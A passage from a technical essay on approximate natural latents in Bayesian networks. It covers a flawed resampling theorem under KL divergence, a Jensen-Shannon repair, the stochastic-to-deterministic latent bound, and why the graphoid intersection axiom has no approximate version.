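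When we redraw a latent, the observables keep their distribution, so only the term for the latent can be nonzero. If we redraw the latent from X2 and then impose the mediation diagram X1 ← Λ → X2, the redraw preserves the joint distribution of X2 and Λ, so only the term for X1 is left. The simple sum of errors is therefore a valid bound in this case too, as Wentworth and Lorell had conjectured from a numerical test.

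### The theorem that relied on redrawing

The failed step mattered to the larger question of whether an approximate stochastic natural latent always implies an approximate deterministic one. In the exact case it does, because we can use the distribution that each observable gives for the latent. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for an approximate version. They withdrew it in August, when they published their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*.

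That proof began by redrawing the latent Λ from one observable, say X1, to make one redundancy diagram exact. The false theorem was then supposed to show that the other redundancy diagram held to within 9ε. For mediation, the proof treated X2 as the redrawn variable instead, since keeping the original Λ and redrawing X2 from X1 gives the same joint distribution, P[X1] P[X2|X1] P[Λ|X1], as redrawing Λ from X1. Applying the false theorem to the redrawn X2 seemed to bound the mediation error by 9ε as well.

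The rest of the proof was a search for Pareto-optimal latents, for which no other latent lowers one of the three errors without raising another. Suppose such a latent satisfies one redundancy diagram exactly, and two of its values can occur with the same observables. The conditions for an optimum imply that we can merge the two values without increasing any error. Once we merge all such values, the observables determine the latent.

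In the example of the foggy mirror and the goose pimples, one of the authors expected this to reduce the temperature to two ranges, one where the mirror fogs and one where it doesn't. But the merging works only if one redundancy diagram holds exactly. Replying to a reader of the August 2025 post, one of the authors called the redrawing step "load bearing" and said latents optimized without it often lacked the necessary structure.

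The proof had also helped to justify the September 2025 paper. Wentworth and Lorell wrote that the proof let them use deterministic natural latents throughout without losing generality, but later added that it had a fatal flaw. The paper's theorems about deterministic latents don't depend on the flawed proof, since their own proofs need only mediation and the Dangly Bit Lemma. But for a while nobody knew whether requiring determinism excluded cases in which a good stochastic latent exists.

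### How much determinism costs

After finding the flaw, Harwood and Gillen tried to prove or refute the larger conjecture directly. They compared the lowest total error a deterministic latent can achieve with the lowest a stochastic latent can achieve. The total is the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors of the kind that applies to that latent.

For any two observables X1 and X2, a constant or a copy of either observable can serve as a deterministic latent. The total error is I(X1;X2) for the constant, H(X1|X2) for a copy of X1 and H(X2|X1) for a copy of X2, so the best deterministic latent has a total error no larger than the smallest of these three.

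For two fair bits, the worst ratio found was about 1.82. It occurs when the bits differ about 11% of the time, where the constant and the copies each have a total error of 0.50 bits. A stochastic latent intermediate between them has a total error of 0.275 bits. If the bits agree, it takes their common value with probability 0.95 and the opposite value otherwise. If they disagree, it is a fair coin flip.

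Harwood and Gillen came close to proving that this is the worst case for two fair bits. They showed that no small change improves the stochastic latent, but they did not rule out a better one far from it. Long automated searches over observables with three values each gave ratios of about 1.79, apart from a few larger ones that they traced to failures of the optimizer.

Harwood and Gillen had hoped to prove the general conjecture by showing that a stochastic latent's error is at least some fixed fraction of the smallest of those three numbers. A reader gave a counterexample to this bound. Suppose the two observables are strings of 2k random bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is an exact deterministic natural latent, so the lowest possible error is zero, but the constant and the copies each have an error of k bits. Harwood and Gillen also tried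 to treat a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. The usual convexity inequality gives a bound in the wrong direction, and the reversed inequalities they tried have constants that grow without limit as the error goes to zero.

The conjecture turned out to be true. A new proof appeared on 11 August 2026, and a notice on the August 2025 post now links to it. Lorell had spent about a month using large language models to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For any two observables with finitely many values, some function of the observables has a total deterministic error of at most 1,771 times the total stochastic error of any latent. A reader who had independently written the conjecture in Lean confirmed that the proof also covers that version.

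Other people have since reduced the constant to below 7, again with a proof in Lean, and a separate computer calculation shows that it must be more than 2. The new proof settles the larger question, but the counterexamples still refute the theorem about redrawing from one observable.

The result bounds the total error, but if we also require the function to mediate at least as well as the stochastic latent, its redundancy errors can be far larger than the latent's. Let X1 be a fair bit and X2 a copy that is wrong with probability 0.1. Suppose the latent shows X1 with probability 0.01 and is blank otherwise. Its mediation error is 0.526 bits, just below the 0.531 bits of a constant function, and its only redundancy error is 0.005 bits. A function that mediates at least as well must be non-constant, and every non-constant function of the two bits has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.469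 bits, about a hundred times the latent's. Showing X1 less often makes this ratio as large as we like. If we accept 0.005 bits more mediation error, we can use the constant function, which has no redundancy error.

### Redrawing the observables themselves

An older construction also uses redrawing but doesn't depend on the false theorem. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (June 2024) builds a latent from the distribution of the observables, without needing a candidate latent. For each observable Xi, it draws a new value X'i from the distribution of Xi given all the other observables. The new values together form the latent X'.

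Suppose the observables are three batches of 500 rolls of one biased die. To get X'1, we draw a bias from its distribution given the other two batches and simulate 500 new rolls with it. We do the same for X'2 and X'3, drawing a new bias each time. This removes the random variation specific to each original batch but preserves what the batches have in common.

The post proves that if any latent satisfies mediation and strong redundancy to within small errors, then X' also satisfies them to within a fixed multiple of those errors. The coefficients on the two kinds of error are 9 and 7, and this 9 is unrelated to the 9 in the failed theorem. The proof needs at least three observables.

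The proof's central step replaces Xi with X'i in a diagram whose only other variables are the other observables. Xi and X'i have exactly the same joint distribution with those observables, so the replacement doesn't change the diagram's error. The proof never assumes that closeness under P implies closeness under a changed distribution, which is where the 2025 argument failed. The counterexamples of October 2025 therefore don't affect these bounds. The remaining steps use the diagram rules. One of them reverses an arrow, and the post's justification is that the reversal creates no loops or colliders.

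The post tests the construction on the normal variable with 24 noisy readings. X' has a mediation error of 0.001 bits and a strong redundancy error of 2.131 bits. Both of its redundancy errors are within 0.01 bits of the original variable's, so X' does about as well without any information about how the readings arose.

Because X' is competitive, its large strong redundancy error also limits how small the errors of any other latent can be. For any latent over these readings, nine times one kind of error plus seven times the other is at least 2.13 bits, so the two errors can't both be below 0.13 bits. The post leaves open whether a similar guarantee holds for two observables.

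## Is KL divergence the right measure of error?

After the counterexamples of October 2025, Wentworth and Lorell could either abandon the step that redraws a latent from one observable or keep it and measure errors differently. In the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, they wrote that KL divergence might be the wrong measure for latents, but that they would want a principled argument for any replacement.

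The errors of merged diagrams add because the diagram rules depend on the chain rule for KL divergence. KL divergence also has a practical meaning as the extra expected log-loss from predicting with the approximate distribution instead of the true one.

However, KL divergence isn't a distance. It changes when we swap the two distributions, and it violates the triangle inequality. Take three coins that land heads with probability 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01. The KL divergence is 0.21 bits from the first coin to the second and 0.86 bits from the second to the third, for a total of 1.07 bits, but it is 2.33 bits from the first to the third. So we can't bound the divergence between two distributions by adding the divergences to and from a third.

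A small KL divergence from P to Q also allows events that are rare under P to be much more common under Q. Suppose P is a fair coin flip, and Q is the same except that the coin lands on its edge 1% of the time. DKL(P || Q) is only 0.0145 bits, but DKL(Q || P) is infinite. The failed theorem had this problem.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two distributions U and V with their average, A = (U + V)/2:

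JS( U || V ) = ½ DKL( U || A ) + ½ DKL( V || A )

It is symmetric, and it is always finite because A allows every outcome that U or V allows.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence also measures how easily we can tell U and V apart. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between U and V, then draws one sample from the chosen distribution. JS(U || V) is the mutual information between the sample and the toss. The toss has only 1 bit of entropy, so JS(U || V) is never more than 1 bit, and it reaches 1 bit only if U and V have no possible outcomes in common.

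For the coin that can land on its edge, the divergence is 0.005 bits. Half the samples come from Q, so 0.5% of all samples are edges, and each edge gives 1 bit of information because it proves the sample came from Q. Heads and tails give almost none. In general, an outcome that has probability z under one distribution and zero under the other contributes z/2 bits.

The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence obeys the triangle inequality, though the divergence itself can violate it. For the three coins, the divergences are 0.05, 0.11 and 0.28 bits, and the first two add up to less than the third. Their square roots are 0.22, 0.33 and 0.53, and the first two add up to slightly more than the third.

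A short calculation relates the new measure to the old one. Writing log(U/V) as log(U/A) + log(A/V) gives

½ DKL( U || V ) = JS( U || V ) + DKL( A || V )

The last term can't be negative, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at most half the KL divergence. When U and V nearly agree on the probability of every outcome, it is about a quarter of the KL divergence. Any diagram that holds to within ε bits of KL divergence therefore holds to within ε/2 bits of Jensen-Shannon divergence. The converse fails in the edge example, where JS(Q || P) is 0.005 bits but DKL(Q || P) is infinite.

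### The theorem on redrawing from one observable

On 31 October 2025, Lorell proved that redrawing does conserve the natural latent conditions under the new measure, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. A diagram's error is now the Jensen-Shannon divergence between P and the product of P's conditionals. Let ε1 be the error of X2 → X1 → Λ, ε2 the error of X1 → X2 → Λ, and εmed the mediation error. If we replace Λ with a latent Λ' drawn from P[Λ|X1], then

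error of X2 → X1 → Λ' = 0

error of X1 → X2 → Λ' ≤ (2√ε1 + √ε2)²

error of X1 ← Λ' → X2 ≤ (2√ε1 + √εmed)²

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives (2√a + √b)² ≤ 5(a + b), so each new error is at most five times the sum of the original errors.

For the proof, let X stand for both observables and define five distributions:

Q = P[X] P[Λ|X1]

S = P[X] P[Λ|X2]

R = P[X] Q[Λ|X2]

M = P[Λ] P[X1|Λ] P[X2|Λ]

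M' = Q[Λ] Q[X1|Λ] Q[X2|Λ]

Let δ be the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. By definition, δ(P,Q) is √ε1, δ(P,S) is √ε2 and δ(P,M) is √εmed. The new latent has the distribution Q, so X2 → X1 → Λ' holds exactly. We still need to bound δ(Q,R) and δ(Q,M').

We first bound how far redrawing moves the joint distribution of X2 and Λ. Ignoring X1 can't increase the Jensen-Shannon divergence, because part of a sample can't give more information about its source than the whole sample does. The distance between P[X2,Λ] and Q[X2,Λ] is therefore at most √ε1.

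We get S from P[X2,Λ], and R from Q[X2,Λ], by adding X1 according to P[X1|X2]. Adding a variable by the same rule on both sides doesn't change the divergence, so δ(S,R) is also at most √ε1. By the triangle inequality,

δ(Q,R) ≤ δ(Q,P) + δ(P,S) + δ(S,R) ≤ 2√ε1 + √ε2

Squaring both sides gives the bound on redundancy.

For mediation, redrawing from X1 preserves the joint distribution of X1 and Λ, so Q[X1|Λ] equals P[X1|Λ]. We can therefore get M from P[X2,Λ], and M' from Q[X2,Λ], by adding X1 according to P[X1|Λ]. So δ(M,M') is at most √ε1, and

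δ(Q,M') ≤ δ(Q,P) + δ(P,M) + δ(M,M') ≤ 2√ε1 + √εmed

(The posted proof takes a slightly longer route. It omits the weight P[X2] from one average and writes the wrong distance in two later lines, but these slips don't affect the result.)

Lorell also tested the bounds numerically on three yes-or-no variables, using random sampling and a search for violations. A reader asked a language model to write a second search, which found no violations, although part of the posted run produced only numerical errors. The failed KL theorem had also seemed to pass its tests, so the proof is much better evidence than either search.

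### The clinic and the noisy copies again

In the clinic example, a patient with infection v gets a mistaken test result with small probability α. The ratio of the new redundancy error to the original one has no upper limit under KL divergence, but we can check by hand that it has one under the new measure.

Redrawing changes the rash only for patients whose test result was a. Patients with infection v and a mistaken result have total probability α/2. None of them has a rash originally, but about half do after redrawing. The probability of the rash outcome rises from zero to about α/4, which contributes α/8 bits to ε1. The probability of the no-rash outcome falls from α/2 to about α/4, which contributes 0.031α bits. Changes among the other patients are negligible, so ε1 is about 0.156α bits, while ε2 is still zero.

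For the new error, we compare Q with R, which spreads the redrawn rashes over all patients with infection v, regardless of test result. Under R, almost all of those rashes belong to patients with a correct test, while under Q they all belong to patients with a mistaken one. Each of these two outcomes has probability α/4 under one distribution and almost zero under the other, so each contributes α/8 bits. Mistaken tests without a rash again contribute 0.031α bits. The total is about 0.281α bits, or 1.80ε1, well below the theorem's bound of 4ε1.

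| α | Ratio under KL | Ratio under Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 3.5 | 1.73 |
| 1/10,000 | 6.9 | 1.80 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 10.2 | 1.80 |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence has no term like the log(1/α) in the KL error, because each outcome contributes at most half the larger of its two probabilities.

The hidden bit with two noisy copies, each wrong with probability 0.1, is a more ordinary case. Under the new measure, its two redundancy errors are 0.051 bits each and its mediation error is zero. After we redraw the bit from X1, the redundancy errors are 0 and 0.085 bits and the mediation error is 0.030 bits. The theorem's bounds here are 0.46 bits for redundancy and 0.20 bits for mediation, several times larger than needed.

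### What happens to the diagram rules

Re-rooting a tree, reversing a covered arrow, and reordering a complete subgraph with no arrows from outside work under any measure because they don't change the product of factors. Splitting a merged node and introducing a new node in last place also don't increase the error under any measure.

The Factorization Transfer Rule fails as stated. In the backup-pump example, the two pumps fail only together, on one day in a million. A model Q in which neither pump ever fails satisfies the diagram with no arrows, and JS(P || Q) is about 0.5 millionths of a bit. But the product of P's own conditionals gives each pump a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing alone, which never happens under P, and makes the double failure almost impossible. These three outcomes contribute about 0.5 millionths of a bit each, so the diagram's error is about 1.5 millionths,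 three times JS(P || Q). With n pumps, the error is about n + 1 times JS(P || Q), as long as failures are rare enough.

Adding an arrow can even make the error larger. Suppose pumps A and B each fail alone with probability 1/10,000, and pumps A, B and C all fail together with probability 1/1,000,000. With no arrows, the error is about 1.0 millionths of a bit. Adding A → B raises it to 1.5 millionths. With the arrow, the factorization includes the joint failure of A and B but usually leaves C working, and in reality A and B never fail together while C works. Without the arrow, it counts the joint failures as separate failures of A and B. Separate failures are already a hundred times more common, so the extra probability hardly matters. Under KL divergence, the same arrow lowers the error from 27 to 21 millionths of a bit.

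The Bookkeeping Theorem therefore fails too, since every distribution that satisfies the diagram with no arrows also satisfies the one with A → B.

We can prove weaker versions of these rules with the triangle inequality. Suppose Q satisfies a diagram over n variables exactly, and let d be δ(P,Q). We replace Q's factors with P's one at a time, starting with the last variable. Replacing the factor for Xi moves the distribution by at most 2d, because changing Q's joint distribution of Xi and its parents to P's moves it by at most d, and restoring Q's distribution of the parents moves it by at most another d. The first variable has no parents, so replacing its factor moves the distribution by at most d. Adding the distance d from P to Q gives a total of at most 2n·d, so the diagram's error under P is at most 4n² times JS(P || Q).

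The table shows how the main rules change. In the last column, "error" means the Jensen-Shannon error of the resulting diagram.

| Rule | Does the KL proof use the chain rule? | What the triangle inequality gives instead |
|---|---|---|
| Factorization Transfer | Yes | error ≤ 4n² × JS(P \|\| Q) |
| Bookkeeping, adding arrows, merging nodes | Yes, through Factorization Transfer | error ≤ 4n² × the original error |
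| Reading off A ← Z → B by d-separation | Yes | error ≤ 16 × the original error |
| Frankenstein, Joint Independence | Yes, through the per-variable split | √error ≤ 2 × the sum of the square roots of the errors, with one term for each variable after the first |
| Stitching | It adds log-ratios directly | needs a new proof |
| Dangly Bit | Yes | √error ≤ √ε + √ε' |

These bounds may not be the best possible. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is a mutual information, so it has a chain rule, but that rule doesn't give the same kind of split. Once we have seen one variable of the sample, the two possible sources are usually no longer equally likely, so the information that the next variable adds is not the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its two conditional distributions.

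Adding square roots also gives much weaker bounds for long proofs. If ten steps each contribute an error of 0.001 bits, the total is 0.01 bits when the errors add, but (10 × √0.001)², or 0.1 bits, when their square roots add. For a hundred steps, the totals are 0.1 bits and 10 bits, and a bound of 10 bits is useless for a quantity that can't exceed 1 bit.

Even the short proof that a mediator determines a redund gives a much weaker bound than it does with KL divergence. Suppose all three starting errors are ε. Attaching two copies of Λ' gives a diagram whose error has a square root of at most 3√ε. Reading off Λ' ← Λ → Λ' then triples this bound on the square root instead of quadrupling it, because every distribution in the argument gives Λ the same probabilities. The final error bound is 81ε, compared with 3ε for KL divergence. If ε is 0.01 bits, these bounds are 0.81 bits and 0.03 bits.

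### What counts as nearly determined

The change also affects what the conclusions mean. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error of Y ← X → Y as H(Y|X). After the change, this error, when small, is about 1.5 times the probability of guessing Y wrongly from X, regardless of how many bits the wrong guess would miss.

In the earlier example, a function of X gives Y correctly 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time Y is a random 1,000-bit string. The error is about 10 bits under KL divergence but only 0.015 bits under Jensen-Shannon divergence. The smaller number is more useful to someone who just needs to guess Y correctly most of the time, but someone who has to store or transmit Y really does need the extra 10 bits.

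In the broken-channel example from *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, Alice thinks the channel almost always works and Bob thinks it almost never does, yet the KL divergence between their distributions is only 50 bits. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence is almost exactly 1 bit, the largest possible value, because one sample is nearly always enough to tell whose distribution it came from. This fits a reader's comment that similar sets of training data must be close by some standard other than KL divergence alone.

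In the version where Alice thinks the channel works one time in a thousand, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between her distribution and Bob's is about 0.0005 bits. Measured the same way, Bob's constant latent has a mediation error of about 0.0005 bits for Alice, so both agents could use it. Both values are small because Jensen-Shannon divergence gives little weight to the case where the channel works, even though the channel transmits a million bits in that case. Under KL divergence, the constant latent's mediation error for Alice is about 1,000 bits.

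### Other measures of error

Lorell's proof uses only two properties of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Its square root obeys the triangle inequality, and it doesn't increase when we ignore a variable or add one by applying the same rule to both distributions. The squared Hellinger distance, which the failed proof used as an approximation to KL divergence, has both properties. The theorem therefore holds for it with the same constants, as long as we don't convert the result back to KL.

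The choice between the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the squared Hellinger distance, Σ (√P − √Q)², matters little, because the first, measured in bits, is always between 0.50 and 0.72 times the second. The Hellinger distance is easier to compute and picture, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence can be interpreted as information. With either measure, the square roots of the errors add.

While looking for a repair, Wentworth and Lorell wanted a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, never grows when the same diagram is imposed on two distributions, and equals the KL divergence when measured from P to its own factorization. They noted that Euclidean distance meets the first two requirements for the redundancy diagrams, but that the third was harder to meet.

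No distance can meet all three requirements for every P. If one did, the argument for δ(Q,R) would bound the new KL error by 2ε1 + ε2, where ε1 and ε2 are now KL divergences, but the clinic example violates that bound. Matching the square root of the KL divergence would give a bound of (2√ε1 + √ε2)², which the example also violates. Wentworth and Lorell asked for the match at only one particular P, which avoids this contradiction but doesn't control the error after redrawing.

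They also considered measuring only the errors in predictions about the observables. To do this, we sum the latent out of the factorization before comparing it with P:

DKL( P[X] || Σ Q[X,Λ] )

where Q is the diagram's product and the sum runs over the values of Λ. The idea was that a latent exists only inside an agent's model, so an error should count only if it affects what the agent predicts about the world.

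A reader pointed out that this makes the redundancy conditions trivial. The factorization for X2 → X1 → Λ is P[X] P[Λ|X1]. Summing over Λ gives P[X], so the error is zero for every latent. Wentworth and Lorell agreed that this form wouldn't work for redundancy.

Summing out Λ also causes trouble for mediation, as another reader suspected. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let Λ record whether they differ. Given Λ alone, each bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the mediation factorization treats them as independent fair bits for either value of Λ. After summing out Λ, the factorization matches P[X] exactly and the error is zero. But Λ and X1 together determine X2, so the ordinary mediation error is 1 bit. An agent who learned Λ and X1 and trusted the diagram would give X2 even odds when its value was certain.

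### The case for keeping KL

In October 2025, Lorell said the Jensen-Shannon divergence looked "somewhat ad-hoc" and was unsure whether to switch the rest of the theory to it. He wanted a better reason for choosing a measure than that it made one theorem work.

A commenter on the Jensen-Shannon post argued that anyone who wishes KL divergence were symmetric is probably using the wrong tool. KL divergence measures the error from modelling a true distribution with a false one, so the two distributions have different roles. The diagram rules fit this description well, because P is given and the factorization approximates it. The Jensen-Shannon divergence treats P and the factorization alike and compares each with their average, which nobody in the problem uses to make predictions.

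Another commenter asked how this applies to subjective probabilities, where there may be no true distribution. One reply was that minds should prefer models with low KL divergence, because KL divergence measures how much worse a mind predicts and compresses data when it uses the wrong distribution. That supports using KL divergence to measure how well a model fits the data an agent expects, but it doesn't show that the agent should care equally about every bit, as the pumps and the 1,000-bit string illustrate.

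Gillen liked the existing errors and also doubted that a new measure was necessary. The August 2026 proof supports his view. In *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, Lorell used the original errors to prove that a good stochastic latent implies a good deterministic one, so this result no longer depends on finding a replacement for KL divergence. One reader has since extended it to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on that number. The extension also uses a sum of KL errors, and it covers the weak and strong redundancy conditions and everything in between.

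Another reader asked why such a simple statement had no simple proof, and whether some intermediate theory was missing or the statement itself was unnatural. Lorell replied that he had no idea and hoped a simpler proof would explain it.

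## Which exact inferences have no approximate version?

In the 1980s, long before the diagram rules, Judea Pearl and Azaria Paz proposed a short list of axioms, now called the graphoid axioms, for deriving independences from other independences. They are slower to use than diagrams. One reader of *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* spent two or three days re-proving the natural-latent theorem with them and got weaker error bounds than Wentworth and Lorell did. But we can check one at a time whether the axioms hold approximately, and one of them does not.

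### The graphoid axioms

Let X, Y, W and Z be variables or sets of variables. The first four axioms hold for every distribution:

- Symmetry: if X is independent of Y given Z, then Y is independent of X given Z.
- Decomposition: if X is independent of Y and W together given Z, then X is independent of Y alone given Z.
- Weak union: under the same assumption, X is also independent of Y given Z and W.
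- Contraction: if X is independent of Y given Z, and independent of W given Y and Z, then X is independent of Y and W together given Z.

To get the approximate versions, we replace each independence with a conditional mutual information:

I(X;Y|Z) = I(Y;X|Z)

I(X;Y|Z) ≤ I(X;Y,W|Z)

I(X;Y|Z,W) ≤ I(X;Y,W|Z)

I(X;Y,W|Z) = I(X;Y|Z) + I(X;W|Y,Z)

The last line is the chain rule. The two inequalities follow from it because conditional mutual information is never negative. So symmetry, decomposition and weak union never increase the error, and contraction adds the errors of its two premises. In a longer proof, the error of the conclusion is at most the sum of the errors of the premises, counting each premise as many times as the proof uses it. The chain-rule proof of the stochastic natural-latent theorem is one example.

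Contraction is also a small case of the Frankenstein Rule. Suppose the variables are in the order Z, X, Y, W. One premise gives a diagram with no arrow from X to Y, and the other gives a diagram with no arrow from X to W. If we copy Y's incoming arrows from the first diagram and W's from the second, the combined diagram has no arrow from X to Y or W.

### The axiom that fails

The fifth axiom is intersection. If X is independent of Y given W and Z, and independent of W given Y and Z, then X is independent of Y and W together given Z. Unlike the other four, it doesn't hold for every distribution, but it holds whenever every combination of values has positive probability.

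The reason is easier to see without Z. Under one premise, the distribution of X given Y and W doesn't change when Y changes, and under the other, it doesn't change when W changes. If every combination of values of Y and W is possible, we can get from any combination to any other by changing one variable at a time, so the distribution of X is the same for all of them.

Let Y be a fair bit, X an exact copy of Y, and W a copy of Y that is wrong with probability 0.001. I(X;W|Y) is zero because W gives no information about X once we know Y. I(X;Y|W) is 0.011 bits, since Y gives little further information about X once we know W. But I(X;Y,W) is 1 bit, 88 times the sum of these two errors. If W is wrong one time in a million, the ratio is about 47,000.

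Some combinations have probability zero in this example because X and Y never differ, but the problem remains when they can. Suppose X is also wrong with probability 0.001, independently of W. Every combination is now possible, so the exact axiom applies. The premises have errors of 0 and 0.009 bits, yet X still shares 0.989 bits of information with Y and W. Reducing the noise makes the ratio of the conclusion's error to the premises' errors as large as we like. Kenig proved that intersection has no finite factor even for strictly positive distributions, using a more elaborate example made of twelve bits.

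The diagram rules don't allow this inference because it would require a loop. The premises correspond to the diagrams X → W → Y and X → Y → W. To remove both arrows out of X, we would have to copy Y's incoming arrow from the first diagram and W's from the second. Y and W would then each have an arrow to the other.

We can calculate exactly how much the conclusion's error exceeds the sum of the premises' errors:

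I(X;Y,W) = I(X;Y|W) + I(X;W|Y) + I(Y;W) − I(Y;W|X)

This is the identity from *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, with X as the latent and Y and W as the observables. The two errors on the right are the latent's redundancy errors, and the term after the minus sign is its mediation error. The conclusion's error therefore exceeds the sum of the redundancy errors by at most I(Y;W), and by exactly I(Y;W) if X mediates between Y and W.

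The premises of the intersection axiom are the two stochastic redundancy conditions, and its conclusion is that the latent contains no information about the observables. If the axiom held approximately with some fixed factor, every latent with small redundancy errors would contain almost no information about the observables. Approximate natural latents can be informative only because the axiom has no such approximate version.

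### Undirected graphs

The failure of intersection matters most for undirected graphs, also called Markov networks, which join variables with plain lines instead of arrows. A common way to build one is to leave out the line between two variables if they are independent given all the others. If a set of variables separates two parts of the graph, a reader concludes that they are independent given that set. Kenig finds that because this conclusion relies on intersection, it has no guarantee when the independences are only approximate.

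Suppose a program takes the three bits from the previous example and removes the line between any two whose conditional mutual information is below 0.01 bits. If X and W are each a copy of Y that is wrong one time in a thousand, I(X;W|Y) is zero, and I(X;Y|W) and I(Y;W|X) are both 0.009 bits, so the program removes all three lines. The resulting graph implies that the bits are independent, although any two of them agree at least 99.8% of the time.

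A directed diagram with no arrows represents the same claim, but its error is 1.98 bits. In the undirected graph, the line between any two variables can be removed by conditioning on the third. The directed diagram doesn't allow this for all three pairs because its variables are ordered. In the order Y, X, W, the term for X is I(X;Y), which doesn't condition on W because W comes later.

In undirected graphs, the errors are bounded if we start from independences between whole parts of the graph, with each independence mentioning every variable, and use only the first four axioms.

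### Bounds from database theory

Database designers have a similar problem. In a table of addresses, the postcode should determine the city and the city should determine the region, but real tables contain mistakes. In *Integrity Constraints Revisited*, Kenig and Suciu (2018) asked when an exact inference about such rules still holds approximately.

To measure the errors, we treat every row of the table as equally likely. The error of the rule for postcodes is then H(city|postcode), the same as for the diagram city ← postcode → city. From the rules for postcodes and cities we get

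H(region|postcode) ≤ H(city|postcode) + H(region|city)

If the errors on the right are 0.02 and 0.01 bits, at most 0.03 bits of uncertainty about the region remain once we know the postcode.

Another kind of rule requires two groups of columns to vary independently. For example, suppose a table lists courses, teachers and textbooks, and every teacher of a course uses every textbook for it. The teacher and the textbook are then independent given the course. Kenig and Suciu call this statement saturated because it involves every column.

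They define an approximate inference as one in which the conclusion's error is at most a constant factor times the sum of the premises' errors. The table compares their factors and Kenig's with those of the diagram rules, for n variables.

| Premises | Conclusion | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| One diagram | Any independence it implies | 1 |
| Several diagrams with a common ordering | A merged diagram | 1 |
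| Saturated independences and determinations | A determination | 1 |
| Saturated independences and determinations | Any independence they imply | at most n/2 |
| Unconditional independences | Any independence they imply | at most n/2 |
| Any independences | Anything provable from Shannon's inequalities | at most (2ⁿ)! |
| The premises of intersection | The conclusion of intersection | none |

A determination is a rule that one set of variables fixes another. The two bounds of n/2 are Kenig's improvements on earlier bounds of n²/4. More precisely, the factor is the number of variables on the smaller side of the conclusion, so it is 1 when the conclusion is that one variable is independent of a group.

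By Shannon's inequalities, adding a variable never lowers the entropy, and conditional mutual information is never negative. The bound (2ⁿ)! is about 21 trillion for four variables, but it has to cover every possible proof, and the largest factor that Kenig and Suciu showed to be necessary is only 3. Anyone with an actual proof can count how often it uses each premise.

The diagram rules have approximate versions because their proofs use only Shannon's inequalities. Every error is a sum of conditional mutual informations, and every step uses the chain rule or drops terms that can't be negative. The Frankenstein Rule has a factor of 1 even when its premises are neither saturated nor unconditional, as long as the diagrams share an ordering.

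Kenig and Suciu also showed that if an inference from saturated premises and determinations fails for any distribution, it fails for one with just two equally likely outcomes, so we only need to check those distributions to test whether it is valid. This test applies to intersection when there are only three variables, because both premises are then saturated. If the three variables are copies of one fair bit, there are two equally likely outcomes, and both premises hold exactly, but the conclusion is wrong by 1 bit.

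### A valid inference with no constant factor

Intersection fails for some distributions even in the exact case, so we might hope that every inference that is always exactly valid has some finite factor. Kenig and Suciu proved that this is false. Their counterexample has four premises:

- C and D are independent given A.
- C and D are independent given B.
- A and B are independent.
- B and C are independent given D.

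C and D are therefore independent. This inference is valid for every distribution, but the following distribution shows that no constant multiple of the errors in the premises bounds the error in the conclusion.

| A | B | C | D | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 − δ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 − δ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | δ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | δ |

If A is 0, C is always 0, and if A is 1, D is always 0, so C and D are independent given A. They are also independent given B, because D is always 0 when B is 0 and C is always 0 when B is 1. A and B are independent because B is a fair bit for either value of A. Only the last premise has an error, of about 2.9δ² bits. The conclusion has an error of about δ bits. When δ is 0.01, the conclusion's error is 34 times the premise's, and when δ is 0.0001, about 3,500 times.

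The proof that the exact inference is valid uses an inequality by František Matúš, which holds for every positive whole number k:

I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + ((k+3)/2)·I(C;D|B) + I(A;B) + ((k−1)/2)·I(B;C|D) + (1/k)·I(B;D|C)

If the four premises hold exactly, only the last term remains. We can make it as small as we like by increasing k, so I(C;D) must be zero. In the approximate case, increasing k also increases the weights on two of the premises, so no single k removes the last term.

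We can still choose the best k for given errors. Suppose that only the last premise has an error, as in the table. A suitable k then gives

I(C;D) ≤ √( 2 · I(B;C|D) · I(B;D|C) )

For δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.023 bits and the true error is 0.0098. When the variables are single bits, I(B;D|C) is at most 1 bit, so the conclusion's error still goes to zero with the premise's error, but only as fast as the square root of the premise's error. Intersection is worse because its premises can have arbitrarily small errors while its conclusion's error is nearly a full bit.

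Kenig and Suciu proved a general result of the same form for any inference that is valid for all distributions and for all limits of their entropies. The conclusion's error is at most λ times the sum of the premises' errors, plus a fraction of the joint entropy of all the variables. We can choose any fraction above zero, but λ may have to grow as the fraction shrinks.

The condition about limits matters. Kaced and Romashchenko (2012), in *Conditional Information Inequalities for Entropic and Almost Entropic Points*, studied inequalities that hold only under exact conditions. One of them, due to Zhang and Yeung, says that if A and B are independent, and also independent given C, then

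I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B)

We can't replace the conditions in this inequality with error terms, however large their coefficients. Kaced and Romashchenko call such inequalities essentially conditional. They also show that this one fails for some limits of entropies. Even adding a term proportional to the joint entropy wouldn't give a valid bound, because that bound would also have to hold for those limits.

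Every proof with the diagram rules gives a finite factor. These results rule out such a factor, so the rules cannot derive the independence of C and D from the four premises, even when the premises hold exactly. The failed theorem about redrawing a latent from one observable also has a true exact version but no constant factor.

### Can anyone list all the rules?

We can make Vanessa Kosoy's question about classifying the rules precise by asking, as she suggested, how hard it is for a computer to decide whether one diagram follows from others.

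With d-separation, we can quickly decide whether one diagram implies another. But Li (2024) proved in *A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies* that no algorithm can always correctly decide whether two diagrams together imply a third.

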